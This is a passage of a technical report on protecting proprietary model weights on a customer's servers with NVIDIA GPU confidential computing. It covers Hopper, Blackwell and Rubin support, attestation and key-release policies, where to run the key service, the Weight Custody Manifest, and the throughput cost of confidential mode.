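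Support for the B300 is less clear. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes it, like the B200, as supporting up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption. NVIDIA also measured the speed of Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, on B300s in confidential mode. At one byte per weight, that model needs 397 GB, and one B300 holds 288 GB, so the test must have used at least two GPUs together. NVIDIA has evidently run this configuration itself, but *Supported Platforms* does not list the B300, so a provider planning to rely on it should get NVIDIA's confirmation first.

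Blackwell GPUs are planned to access the confidential VM's memory directly instead of through the bounce buffer. Direct access relies on Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) to secure the PCIe link and the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) to admit the GPU to that memory. The processor and the GPU must both support these industry standards, and any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through intact.

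Nertney and Mandakolathur describe direct access as an alternative for Blackwell in one passage, given the right processor, firmware and driver, and as a future option in another. The second description was accurate, since NVIDIA's driver still supported only bounce buffers in 2026. The delay affects speed more than secrecy because both methods put only ciphertext on the PCIe link, though with direct access the host would no longer have a copy of that ciphertext in its memory.

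### Does Blackwell encrypt its GPU memory?

The RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition encrypts its memory, which is outside the GPU package. The B200 and B300 have HBM inside the package, and NVIDIA's documents don't clearly state whether these GPUs encrypt it. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the related B100 encrypts its HBM.

The best evidence that the B200 lacks memory encryption is in NVIDIA's release notes. They introduce the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 in almost identical paragraphs, which both cover the bounce buffer and the lack of key rotation, but only the RTX PRO 6000's paragraph mentions memory encryption. NVIDIA would probably have mentioned it for the B200 too if the B200 had it.

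Neither Nertney and Mandakolathur nor Supermicro shows that Blackwell's HBM is encrypted. Nertney and Mandakolathur seem to suggest it is when they write that the hypervisor cannot reach the keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories". But they are writing about Hopper and Blackwell together, and Hopper's HBM is unencrypted, so they may be referring loosely to the keys for data entering and leaving the GPU. Supermicro says that code and data "remain encrypted during computation", but the GPU has to decrypt the weights before it can multiply by them.

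The documents suggest that HBM on the B200 is unencrypted, but NVIDIA has not directly said whether it is. Encryption would matter mainly for physical attacks on the GPU package, since the firewall has to stop software attacks in either case.

### Whole racks: Grace Blackwell and Rubin

The largest protected group listed in *Supported Platforms* is eight GPUs. NVIDIA's rack-scale systems join 72 GPUs over NVLink, and NVIDIA markets them as supporting confidential computing, but the documents that list supported configurations do not yet include them.

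The first of these racks combine Blackwell GPUs with Grace, NVIDIA's own processor. Supermicro advertises its GB300 NVL72 with NVIDIA Confidential Computing. In the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a user asked whether the GB200 lacks the feature, as the GB10, a smaller Grace Blackwell chip, does. The reply was that the limitation is "specific to the GB10". This implies that the GB200 has the feature, but the reply doesn't cover which software versions support it or how many GPUs one confidential VM can use.

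*Supported Platforms* lists neither the GB200 nor the GB300. The processors it lists are all AMD chips with SEV-SNP or Intel chips with TDX. Grace, the CPU in both the GB200 and GB300, uses the Arm architecture and has neither technology, so a confidential VM on a Grace rack would need another way to keep its memory from the host. A provider should ask for documentation of that protection before placing weights on such a rack.

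NVIDIA makes a more specific claim for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. It describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as one security domain of 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera processors and the connections between them. NVIDIA is therefore promising to protect its own processor, which is also Arm-compatible, as well as its GPUs. The encryption will have to run faster, since VentureBeat puts Rubin's NVLink at 3.6 terabytes per second for each GPU, twice Blackwell's speed.

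NVIDIA adds that the domain protects "GPU execution, memory, and register states". It is unclear from this wording whether Rubin encrypts its memory or, like Hopper, protects unencrypted data with a firewall.

NVIDIA says on its product page that Rubin supports confidential computing, and refers readers to a list of supported platforms. The list for confidential containers has no Rubin entry, possibly because it covers only one way of deploying a model. Support could differ for Confidential Bare Metal, another NVIDIA option, in which the model provider controls the whole host. NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* warns that "support status changes quickly", so a provider needs to check the exact combination of GPU, processor, firmware and driver.

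CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a smaller Rubin system, the HGX Rubin NVL8, which connects eight GPUs in servers with x86 processors, the type that AMD and Intel make. These servers may be easier to fit into existing setups because they could use the same kinds of confidential VM as today's Blackwell servers.

The table sets out the protections by generation. "Listed" means that *Supported Platforms* includes the configuration.

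| Hardware | PCIe or other processor link | NVLink | GPU memory | Largest protected group | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200), ordinary confidential mode | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Not available | Unencrypted, behind a firewall | 1 GPU | Listed |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Plaintext | Unencrypted, behind a firewall | 8 GPUs and 4 switches | Listed |
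| Blackwell B200 | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted | No encryption documented | 8 GPUs | Listed |
| Blackwell B300 | Encrypted | Encrypted | No encryption documented | 8 GPUs | Announced and benchmarked by NVIDIA, not listed |
| Blackwell RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Not available | Encrypted | 1 GPU | Listed |
| Grace Blackwell racks (GB200, GB300) | Not specified | Not specified | No encryption documented | Not specified | GB300 advertised, neither listed |
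| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Inside the announced security domain | Inside the announced security domain | "Protected", method not specified | 72 GPUs | Announced, not listed |

### When the model spans several servers

A provider might still need more than one server, for instance to run a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight on H100s. Traffic between the servers then leaves NVLink and crosses an ordinary network, which the host operator runs.

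Data-centre GPUs normally exchange data between servers using GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without involving the processor. NVIDIA's release notes list it as incompatible with confidential computing. The reason is easy to see, because the network card belongs to the host, and the GPU's firewall exists to keep the host's devices out. The data has to take a longer route:

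1. The sending GPU's copy engine encrypts the data and writes it to the bounce buffer.
2. The confidential VM on that server decrypts it in private memory.
3. The VM encrypts it again, with a key it shares with the confidential VM on the other server, and hands it to the network card.
4. The second VM decrypts it, then encrypts it for its own GPU.
5. The receiving GPU's copy engine decrypts it.

Confidential mode encrypts the traffic between each VM and its GPU, but the provider's software has to encrypt the traffic between the two VMs. If it doesn't, the host's network staff can read that traffic without opening a server, because many network switches can be set to copy all traffic to another port. An unencrypted network link is therefore much easier to exploit than Hopper's plaintext NVLink.

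The longer route also adds delay, but a provider can reduce the traffic by putting the first 50 layers of a 100-layer model on one server and the last 50 on the other. Each token's data then crosses the network once, whereas splitting every matrix across both servers would require 200 exchanges. If the data passed between layers is a list of 16,000 numbers at two bytes each, each token sends 32 kilobytes across the network. Within each server, the GPUs can still split matrices and exchange results over NVLink.

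Two servers linked in this way remain two separate trusted execution environments. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, programs cannot pass memory handles (references that let one program use another's GPU memory) beyond the trusted boundary. The provider must therefore check each server separately, and the two VMs must verify each other before they exchange data.

If the provider encrypts the whole weights file under one key, an administrator who breaks the protection on either server gets the entire model. Encrypting each server's share under its own key, and releasing to each server only the key it needs, would limit the loss to half the model.

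## How does a machine prove that it may receive the decryption key?

When the hospital's server starts, it has the encrypted weights on disk but no key to decrypt them. The provider can't build the key into the guest image, because the image is normally unencrypted and an administrator could find the key there. Instead, the provider has to release the key later, once it has evidence that the approved image is running on hardware that hides its memory from the hospital's staff.

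Two services make that decision. The verifier checks the evidence against approved values, and the key broker hands over the key once the verifier has accepted the evidence. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* gives the sequence for a proprietary model on a customer's own servers:

1. The provider builds and signs the guest image, encrypts the weights and writes a release policy.
2. The host administrators configure the server and start the image in a confidential VM.
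3. The verifier sends the VM a nonce, a fresh random number.
4. Software in the VM collects evidence from the processor and the GPU, all tied to that nonce.
5. The verifier checks the evidence against the policy.
6. The key broker sends the key to the VM over a secure channel.
7. The VM decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts accepting requests.

### Wrapping the key

The provider encrypts the weights with a random data key, *D*. It then encrypts, or wraps, *D* with a second key, *W*. The hospital's disks can safely hold both results:

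*Enc(D, weights)* and *Enc(W, D)*

With AES-256, *D* is 32 bytes long however large the model is, so the terabyte of weights never has to pass through the key service, which stores *W* and includes the key broker. A well-built key service uses *W* to unwrap *D* but has no command that outputs *W*. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that access then depends on permission under the service's policy rather than on knowing a key. The provider can log every request and refuse later ones, but it can't take *D* back from a VM that already has it.

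Every cipher has a limit on how much data it can safely encrypt under one key, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that model weights are more likely than most files to exceed it because they are so large. AES-GCM also limits a single encryption to about 69 gigabytes, so a terabyte of weights must be split into at least 15 separately encrypted pieces. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against protecting too many copies of a model with the same wrapping key, since a thief who obtained the key could decrypt any of those copies they found.

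Even with wrapping, a host administrator can keep the encrypted file for years in the hope that the key leaks or the cipher is broken, so the provider still has some reason to limit who can copy it.

### Measuring the guest image

The host administrator starts the guest image and could substitute a different one. The processor doesn't prevent this, but it records measurements that let the verifier detect the substitution.

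On Intel's TDX, the evidence has four kinds of field that the verifier needs to check, according to CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a security company's test of confidential VMs with H100s on Google Cloud:

- **MRSEAM** is the measurement of the TDX module, the Intel software that manages confidential VMs on the processor.
- **MRTD** is the measurement of the VM's initial memory, which typically contains its firmware.
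- **RTMR0 to RTMR3** are four registers for measurements taken later, such as those of the operating system's kernel.
- **REPORTDATA** is 64 bytes that software inside the VM can fill as it likes.

The four registers can record a long series of components because each new measurement is mixed into the old value. If a register holds *R* and the next component has hash *m*, the new value is

*R′ = H(R ‖ m)*

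where *H* is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Software in the VM can add to a register but can't set it to a chosen value. Each stage of start-up measures the next one before running it, so a modified kernel has already changed the register by the time it gains control. It has no feasible way to restore the expected value.

### Collecting the evidence

Before asking for evidence, the VM generates a new key pair and keeps the private key in its protected memory. It will use this pair to receive *D*. It then requests a report from the GPU, and puts a hash of everything that belongs together into the processor's 64-byte field:

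*REPORTDATA = H(nonce ‖ public key ‖ GPU report)*

Systems differ in exactly what they include here, but SHA-512, a common hash function, gives a result of exactly 64 bytes.

A TDX VM can't sign evidence for outsiders to verify, so it sends a local report to the Quoting Enclave, a separate protected program on the same server, which signs it with an attestation key. A processor-specific key certifies the attestation key, and Intel's certificates authenticate the processor. On AMD's SEV-SNP, a security processor built into the chip signs the report.

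The GPU includes the nonce in its own report and signs the report with the attestation key it derived at its last reset, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes for Hopper. Gu and colleagues found that the verifier needs five certificates to trace that signature to NVIDIA. The GPU supplies the certificates for its attestation key and device identity, and the driver supplies the other three, ending with NVIDIA's root certificate. A forger would need a private key from this chain. The report also contains firmware measurements and data that identifies the firmware and driver versions.

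### Checking the evidence

The verifier first confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. Otherwise, an administrator could record good evidence, change the server and then send the old evidence again. The verifier then checks the signatures and certificates, checks whether the certificates have been revoked, and compares the measurements with the reference values, which are the measurements the provider has approved.

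NVIDIA runs three online services for GPU attestation. One checks attestation reports, another publishes reference values, and the third answers queries about revoked certificates. The reference values come in signed files, one for each driver and firmware version, as the listing in IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* shows.

A provider can also use one service to verify both kinds of evidence. Intel (2026) offers Trust Authority, which checks the TDX evidence itself, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service and combines the results in one signed token. A request can cover up to eight GPUs, enough for the largest protected group that NVIDIA lists. If NVIDIA's service is slow, the nonce may expire before the result arrives, and if it is down, Intel issues no token. Intel's optional local GPU verifier reduces this dependence, but it still fetches reference values and revocation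 data from NVIDIA, which is difficult for a hospital whose servers have no outside connection.

The provider must also trust whoever runs the verifier, since a dishonest or compromised verifier could approve anything. CENSUS recommends that the recipient of a token check its signature and compare its fields with the original evidence, instead of relying on the verdict alone.

### Delivering the key to the right VM

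These checks establish that a suitable VM exists, but not that the broker is communicating with that VM. A host administrator could start the approved image properly, intercept its evidence and send it to the broker over their own connection. The evidence would pass the checks because it is genuine and the nonce is fresh. If the broker then replied with *D*, the administrator would have the key to the weights.

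The public key hashed into REPORTDATA prevents this. The broker unwraps *D*, encrypts it with that public key and returns the result. The administrator can still intercept the reply, but only the VM has the private key needed to read it. A substituted public key would not match the hash in REPORTDATA, which the processor has signed. The private key is lost when the VM stops, so a restarted VM must repeat attestation.

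All this depends on correct code in the broker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a key service that validates attestation signatures incorrectly, which would let an attacker replace the guest image and still pass attestation.

### Why the processor and GPU evidence must belong together

Processor evidence covers only the confidential VM, and GPU evidence covers only the GPU. A provider that checked only the GPU could release the key to an ordinary virtual machine attached to an H100 that passes the check, and the hypervisor could read the key there. Intel therefore describes a GPU on its own as an incomplete TEE.

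The GPU's evidence is also limited, because its "driver" measurements don't appear to cover the driver running in the VM. A user in the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* compiled and loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver, and the measurement check still passed. This is one user's report, but it fits the design, because the GPU has no obvious way to measure software in the processor's memory. A provider that wants to know which driver is handling the weights must check the measurement of the guest image.

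Checking both kinds of evidence isn't enough if they can come from different machines. Suppose the hospital's administrator has two servers:

- Server A runs the approved guest image in a real confidential VM, but its GPU has confidential mode switched off.
- Server B has a GPU in full confidential mode.

The verifier requests processor evidence from the VM and GPU evidence through the hospital's management network. The administrator passes the first request to server A and the second to server B. Both answers have valid signatures and match the reference values. Both also contain the right nonce, because the administrator gave it to both machines. The broker releases *D* to the VM on server A. Unless the guest image has its own check, the VM loads the weights into server A's GPU, where the host can read them.

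The hash in REPORTDATA closes this gap if the approved guest image itself collects the GPU evidence from the same GPU that authenticated when the driver negotiated its keys. The administrator can't attach server B's report afterwards without changing the hash. The host might try to relay all the GPU traffic to server B, but then only server B's GPU, which is in confidential mode, would have the keys to decrypt the weights.

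In this arrangement, trust starts with the processor, as it does in *C8s* (2026), a design for running groups of confidential VMs. The verifier trusts the processor's evidence about the guest image, and trusts the guest image to have requested attestation from the right GPU. If an attacker can forge the processor's evidence, the GPU check becomes unreliable too. In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues used a stolen Intel signing key to pass off another computer's GPU attestation as their own.

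Standards for combined evidence are still in draft. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for the verifier's answer. Staff of Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA wrote it for Microsoft's Azure cloud. Under the proposal, the broker releases secrets only if every component is trusted and bound to the others. An optional field records whether the components are bound, as "true", "false" or "unknown". A release policy should require "true", because a rule that only rejects "false" would also accept "unknown" or a missing field.

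Their draft doesn't yet suit the largest models. It assumes that the secrets released to each GPU stay on that GPU and that GPUs don't share confidential data over NVLink, but eight GPUs running a split model do share such data. It also assumes that the hardware doesn't change after start-up, so adding a GPU later would require attesting everything again.

In *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation*, Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad (2026), who work at Microsoft and NVIDIA, write that attesting a whole server currently takes a separate transaction for each device, and no single signed document ties one nonce to all of them. They propose that a security chip on the server sign one token containing a hash of each device's evidence. Each device would still have to include the nonce in its own signed evidence, or an attacker could combine fresh evidence from the server with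 an old report from a GPU. The draft is meant for operators checking their own platforms and doesn't cover attestation by tenants, such as the model provider. Their scheme also doesn't prove which slot a device occupies or prevent relaying over the server's internal bus.

### A policy and four requests

Suppose the provider writes this release policy for the hospital. The version numbers are invented.

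1. All evidence contains the verifier's nonce, which is less than five minutes old.
2. All signatures trace back to Intel or NVIDIA, and nobody has revoked any certificate involved.
3. The guest image's measurements match those of image 7, and the VM's debug setting is off.
4. The GPU firmware is version 12 or 13, and its measurements match NVIDIA's reference values.
5. The GPU has confidential computing on and developer-tools mode off.
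6. REPORTDATA matches the hash of the nonce, the VM's public key and the GPU report.

The debug setting in condition 3 matters because, as Kostal and colleagues' draft explains, the host can read the private memory of a TDX VM in debug mode. The hospital's server makes four requests:

| Condition | Approved set-up | Changed guest image | Old GPU firmware | Developer-tools mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
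| 1. Fresh nonce | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Signatures and revocation | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3. Guest image | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| 4. GPU firmware | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| 5. GPU mode | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |
| 6. Evidence bound together | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Broker releases the key | Yes | No | No | No |

Suppose an administrator adds a line to image 7's start-up script to copy the decrypted weights to a shared disk. The confidential VM is still real and the processor still signs its evidence, but the changed script produces a different measurement. The administrator can't report the old one because the processor takes the measurement in its evidence from the registers.

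The GPU in this request is running old firmware, version 9, which has a known flaw. The policy has to name versions because NVIDIA publishes reference values for each one, and the verifier uses the file for the version the GPU reports. Unmodified version 9 firmware therefore matches its reference values, and the measurement comparison, one of the 31 results for each GPU in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, would succeed. A provider that checked only NVIDIA's overall result would probably accept this GPU unless NVIDIA had revoked the certificate behind the old reference values.

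In the developer-tools case, the administrator has changed only the GPU's mode. NVIDIA's list of claims includes one for whether the GPU's debug facilities are on, but doesn't name developer-tools mode. Before relying on that claim, a provider should put a GPU into the mode and confirm that the broker refuses it. The "GPU ready" bit can't replace the claim, because CENSUS found that the attestation report doesn't include it.

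A strict policy also blocks the model after an honest mistake. If the hospital installs firmware version 14 as routine maintenance, the model won't start again until the provider adds that version to condition 4. Writing "version 12 or later" would avoid the outage, but it would also approve firmware the provider has never examined.

If the provider finds a serious bug in image 7 and ships image 8, but leaves image 7 on the list of approved images, an administrator can start image 7, exploit the bug and take the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The provider has to remove image 7 as soon as the hospital can move to its replacement, and sooner if the bug is bad enough to justify taking the model offline.

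### Where should the key service run?

Anyone who can change the release policy can add a machine of their own to it, so the key service needs at least as much protection as the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for it:

| Location | Risk removed | Risk added |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company's key service, in the provider's account | The provider doesn't have to build a key service, and some cloud services can already check attestation | The cloud company, or an intruder in the provider's account, can change the policy and decrypt the weights |
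| A machine that the provider owns | A cloud company or an intruder in a cloud account can no longer edit the policy | Requests cross an outside network, and the provider must protect the keys and check attestation correctly itself |
| Inside the TEE that runs the model | The wrapping key never leaves the TEE, and no request crosses an outside network | The provider must still build the service, and the TEE may have nowhere to keep the key after a restart |

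In their example for the cloud company's service, an intruder has stolen the provider's administrator login at Amazon's cloud. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in storage and the key that wraps them, edits the policy to give themselves access, and decrypts the file without having to attack the TEE. A careful provider can restrict who edits the policy, but the cloud company still operates the service and could bypass the policy.

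If the hospital allows an outbound connection, moving the service to the provider's own machine is the best option for the hospital case. The hospital's administrators then cannot open the key store or edit the policy. They can block the connection, which stops the model from starting but reveals nothing.

RAND's SL4 effectively requires the option inside the TEE. To work around the lack of storage there, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping one TEE running permanently, with the key only in its encrypted memory. A power cut would destroy the key, so the provider would need a second such TEE or some way to supply the weights again.

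In NVIDIA's sequence, the provider uploads its keys and policy to a key service in the customer's building. The model can then restart when the hospital is offline, but this conflicts with Pattern Labs and Anthropic's rule that only the model owner should control a key service protected only by software policies. On an ordinary server, the hospital's administrators could read the wrapping key from memory, just as they could read unprotected weights. An on-site key service therefore needs its own confidential VM, as in the design in Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*. The provider would verify the key service's attestation before giving it any keys, and the key service would then verify the attestation of the model's servers.

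The provider can keep the key service disconnected most of the time, wherever it runs, because the VM needs *D* only when it loads the weights. For particularly dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest bringing the service online only for those moments, which gives an intruder less time to try their own requests.

### Can both sides trust the guest image?

A matching measurement identifies the running program, but an approved program can be unsafe. If image 7 has a function that exports the decrypted weights, attestation will still confirm that the hospital is running image 7.

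The provider wants to be sure that the image can't leak the weights, and the hospital wants to be sure that it can't send out patient records. They can both check this if they can read the source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two arrangements, shared source and open source. Under shared source, the model owner and the operator jointly own the code and each audits it. Under open source, anyone can audit it, including customers who are neither the model owner nor the operator.

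Publishing the code does not have to reveal the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the image to be a generic loader that receives the weights and the model's architecture in encrypted form, so one image can serve many models and rarely needs to change. Some providers may still object to publishing the code, because fast inference code can itself be valuable.

Reading the source code isn't enough to know what the compiled program does. Whoever builds the program, or an intruder in the build system, could insert code that appears in no source file. There are two main ways to check that the compiled program matches its source.

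With a reproducible build, the same source code always produces the same file. The provider builds the image and publishes it, the hospital builds it independently, and the two compare hashes. Every stage has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to assembling the container and packaging the final image, because a single different timestamp changes the hash. The comparison can't detect a compromised compiler if both parties use it, because they will get the same compromised image. This is a realistic concern, since a 2016 conference talk cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic showed that developers were downloading a vendor's enclave-building tools over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

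If the build isn't reproducible, the hospital can have specialists compare the compiled program with the source, using tools such as BinDiff. This binary analysis takes more skill and is less certain, because the analyst has to judge whether each difference is harmless. A third party could also build the image, check it by either method and publish the results. The hospital and the provider would then both depend on that party's work.

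The last link is between the image and the measurements in the evidence. CENSUS tested whether an outsider can calculate these measurements in advance. It took a standard Ubuntu 24.04 image, combined the kernel and its start-up settings into one file, ran the image in a TDX VM on Google Cloud and compared the expected values with the evidence. RTMR1 matched exactly. CENSUS didn't calculate RTMR0, which is harder to predict because it depends on events during start-up. It could reproduce MRTD, the firmware measurement, with a tool from Google. An auditor could therefore confirm which firmware was running on that platform, but couldn't read all of its source code because part of it isn't public.

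On a server in the hospital's own building, the provider can choose the VM's firmware and include it in the image, which should also contain everything else that handles the weights. Confidential AI, which runs containers inside confidential VMs, found that a launch measurement can't distinguish two VMs running different containers, because it covers only what is present when the VM starts. Any container started later on the same machine could have requested another container's secrets, so the company had to add a separate identity for each container. A provider with only one program to run can avoid the problem by building that program into the measured image and allowing nothing else to start.

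### The Weight Custody Manifest

Each provider currently has to design its own release policy and write the code that enforces it. In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed open standard for these policies. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, saying that the standard "protects the model from the customer".

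The manifest is a file that travels with the model. As Siddique describes it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, it identifies the weights, lists the approved measurements of the software that may serve them and states which hardware evidence the broker must receive. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign it. The broker must have the approved manifest's identity stored in advance. Otherwise an administrator could write a permissive manifest, sign it with their own keys and present it with the request.

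The exchange follows the protocol above. The manifest can require GPU evidence but doesn't always, so a provider whose weights will be in GPU memory has to ask for this requirement.

The standard's main addition is that a VM must renew its authorisation at set intervals, or stop serving the model and erase its key. A broker can't take back a key it has released, but with this rule, withdrawing approval for image 7 would eventually stop machines that are already running it. However, the software inside the VM must enforce the rule, and it needs a clock that the host can't turn back. Siddique also warns that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove that the key has gone from memory.

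OPAQUE's public demonstration tests the protocol's logic but no hardware. It runs the broker and the VM's software as one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. When Siddique ran it with two requests, the broker released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one because that measurement wasn't on the accepted list. All 91 cases in the accompanying test suite pass, but they use made-up root certificates and omit the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence.

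OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. These runs are better evidence that the design can work on real machines, though the report of them comes from the company that wrote the standard. Siddique calls the test results a self-test and says the format needs independent implementations. Until those exist, a provider that adopts the manifest should test the three refusals in the table on the hospital's own hardware before sending real weights.

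## How much speed does it cost, and who runs proprietary models this way?

Confidential mode usually reduces the throughput (tokens per second) of an already loaded model by 1 to 8 percent on well-tuned software, but can reduce it by more than a third on software not adapted to it. The loss varies this much because confidential mode slows communication between the processor and the GPU but hardly affects the GPU's own arithmetic, and some programs communicate far more than others.

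### Where the time goes

Copying data to the GPU takes longer in confidential mode because the processor has to encrypt the data and pass it through the bounce buffer. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured copies into a B300 at 55.5 gigabytes per second with the mode off and 11.3 with it on. An older H200 reached 10.0 with the mode on, so a newer GPU barely increases the copy speed.

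Adding processor threads doesn't help either. Asad and Grunseid found that one processor core could encrypt 13.9 gigabytes per second, and that NVIDIA's software kept only about one core busy per GPU however many threads the program used. Yin and Wang reached 34 gigabytes per second on the B300 by running several processes at once, each with its own CUDA context (a working session on the GPU). The GPU has a fixed number of channels for encrypted copies, so NVIDIA caps the number of contexts, which limits this approach.

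Confidential mode also delays each command. To produce one token, the GPU runs hundreds of small programs, and the processor normally launches each of them separately. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 microseconds per launch on a B200 with the mode off and 15.7 with it on, a difference of about 12 microseconds. The widely used inference program vLLM makes about 185 launches per step, where a step produces one token for every conversation in progress, so the expected delay is

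*185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms per step*

This is close to the measured result for Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion weights. With eight conversations in progress, each step took 4.51 milliseconds with confidential computing off and 6.79 with it on, so throughput fell by a third.

Software can avoid most of these launches with a CUDA graph, which records a sequence of GPU programs once and replays it with a single command. Asad and Grunseid tested this with a program that imitates a language model and makes 181 launches per step. Confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long without a graph, but only 1.04 times as long with one.

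Yin and Wang found a different cause for the slowdown on their B300. With 128 conversations in progress, the time per token rose from 21.5 to 30.2 milliseconds, far more than 185 launches would explain. They traced nearly all of the increase to six small copies that vLLM makes at each step, each of which took about 1.4 milliseconds instead of 0.03. They put the fixed setup time for an encrypted copy at about 0.33 milliseconds, roughly a quarter of the 1.4. vLLM is designed to make these copies while the GPU does other work, but in confidential mode the program has to wait for each one.

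Changing one setting to stop vLLM from attempting overlap raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 with confidential mode off. The two teams used different GPUs, software versions and loads, so each may be right about its own server. Either way, changes to the inference software recovered much of the lost speed.

### Why long computations lose little

Once loaded into the GPU's memory, the weights stay there unencrypted, and the GPU can multiply by them at its normal speed. Yin and Wang ran 96,000 chained matrix multiplications in one CUDA graph on a B300 in 7.03 seconds with confidential mode off and 7.04 seconds with it on. A separate test of GPU memory ran 9 percent slower with confidential mode on. Little data crosses the bus during this work because the GPU returns only a few bytes for each new token.

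The remaining delay matters less when each step contains more arithmetic. If a step normally takes *t* milliseconds and confidential mode adds *d*, the share of throughput lost is

*d / (t + d)*

In Asad and Grunseid's figures, confidential computing adds a delay of 2.28 milliseconds to a step that otherwise takes 4.51 milliseconds, which reduces speed by 34 percent. If the server handled more conversations at once and each step took 22 milliseconds, the same delay would reduce speed by 9 percent. A busy server therefore tends to lose a smaller share of its speed than a quiet one running short steps.

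Splitting a model across several Blackwell GPUs slows it further, because the traffic between them on NVLink is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid found that this slowed direct copies between B200s by 11 to 18 percent. They put the loss at about 10 percent for the combined exchanges that a split model uses, but the speeds they list for adding results together fall from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, a 16 percent loss.

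### Loading and swapping models

Suppose the hospital loads a trillion-weight model, stored at one byte per weight, onto eight B300s. At the rates Yin and Wang measured, copying the weights one GPU at a time would take

*1,000 GB ÷ 11.26 GB/s ≈ 89 seconds*

compared with 18 seconds in ordinary mode. Filling all eight GPUs at once could reduce this to about 11 seconds, if every transfer kept its full speed. The confidential VM also has to decrypt the weights file first. At 13.9 gigabytes per second, that would take one core about 72 seconds, although several cores can share the work because the file is already split into separately encrypted pieces.

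Loading programs can be much slower than the hardware allows. OpenAI's public model GPT-OSS-120B takes up 63 gigabytes, which should transfer to a B300 in under six seconds. vLLM's standard loader took 287 seconds, and Yin and Wang reduced this to 8.4 seconds with a loader designed for confidential mode. They call the difference a 34-fold slowdown, but both runs used confidential mode, and they give no time for the standard loader without it. The comparison therefore measures the gain from a better loader and doesn't show how much confidential mode itself slows loading.

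A few minutes at start-up matter a great deal to an operator that keeps swapping models, though hardly at all to a hospital that runs one model for weeks. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested one H100 that switched among three models of seven or eight billion weights each. Throughput was 45 to 70 percent higher with confidential mode off, so turning it on reduced throughput by 31 to 41 percent. With a 40-second deadline, the server answered about 50 percent of requests in time with the mode on and 70 percent with it off. Inference speed didn't change, and nearly all of the difference came from loading the models.

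Moving a conversation's stored data causes a similar slowdown. Inference software keeps intermediate results from each conversation so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text, and it may move them to processor memory when the GPU is full. In Yin and Wang's test, bringing 1.1 gibibytes of these results back raised the wait for the first token of an answer from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Turning off vLLM's overlap setting cut the wait to 413 milliseconds.

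### What the measurements show

The table gives the share of ordinary throughput lost in each test. It includes results from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, a July 2026 study by Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla's Anonym. None of the tests involved swapping models.

| Source | Hardware | Model and load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100 NVL, AMD processor | Llama2 7B, various batch and prompt sizes | 4–8% |
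| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, Intel TDX | GPT-OSS-120B, 1.19 requests per second | 1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, Intel TDX | Qwen3.6-27B, continuous generation | 13% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, Intel TDX | Two mixture-of-experts models, continuous generation | 25–28% |
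| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Intel TDX | Qwen3-8B, 16–64 conversations, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Intel TDX | Qwen2.5-72B, 1–32 conversations, patched software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, Intel TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 conversations, patched software | About 3% |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300, Intel TDX | Qwen3.5-397B, 4–256 conversations, patched software | 1–7.5% |

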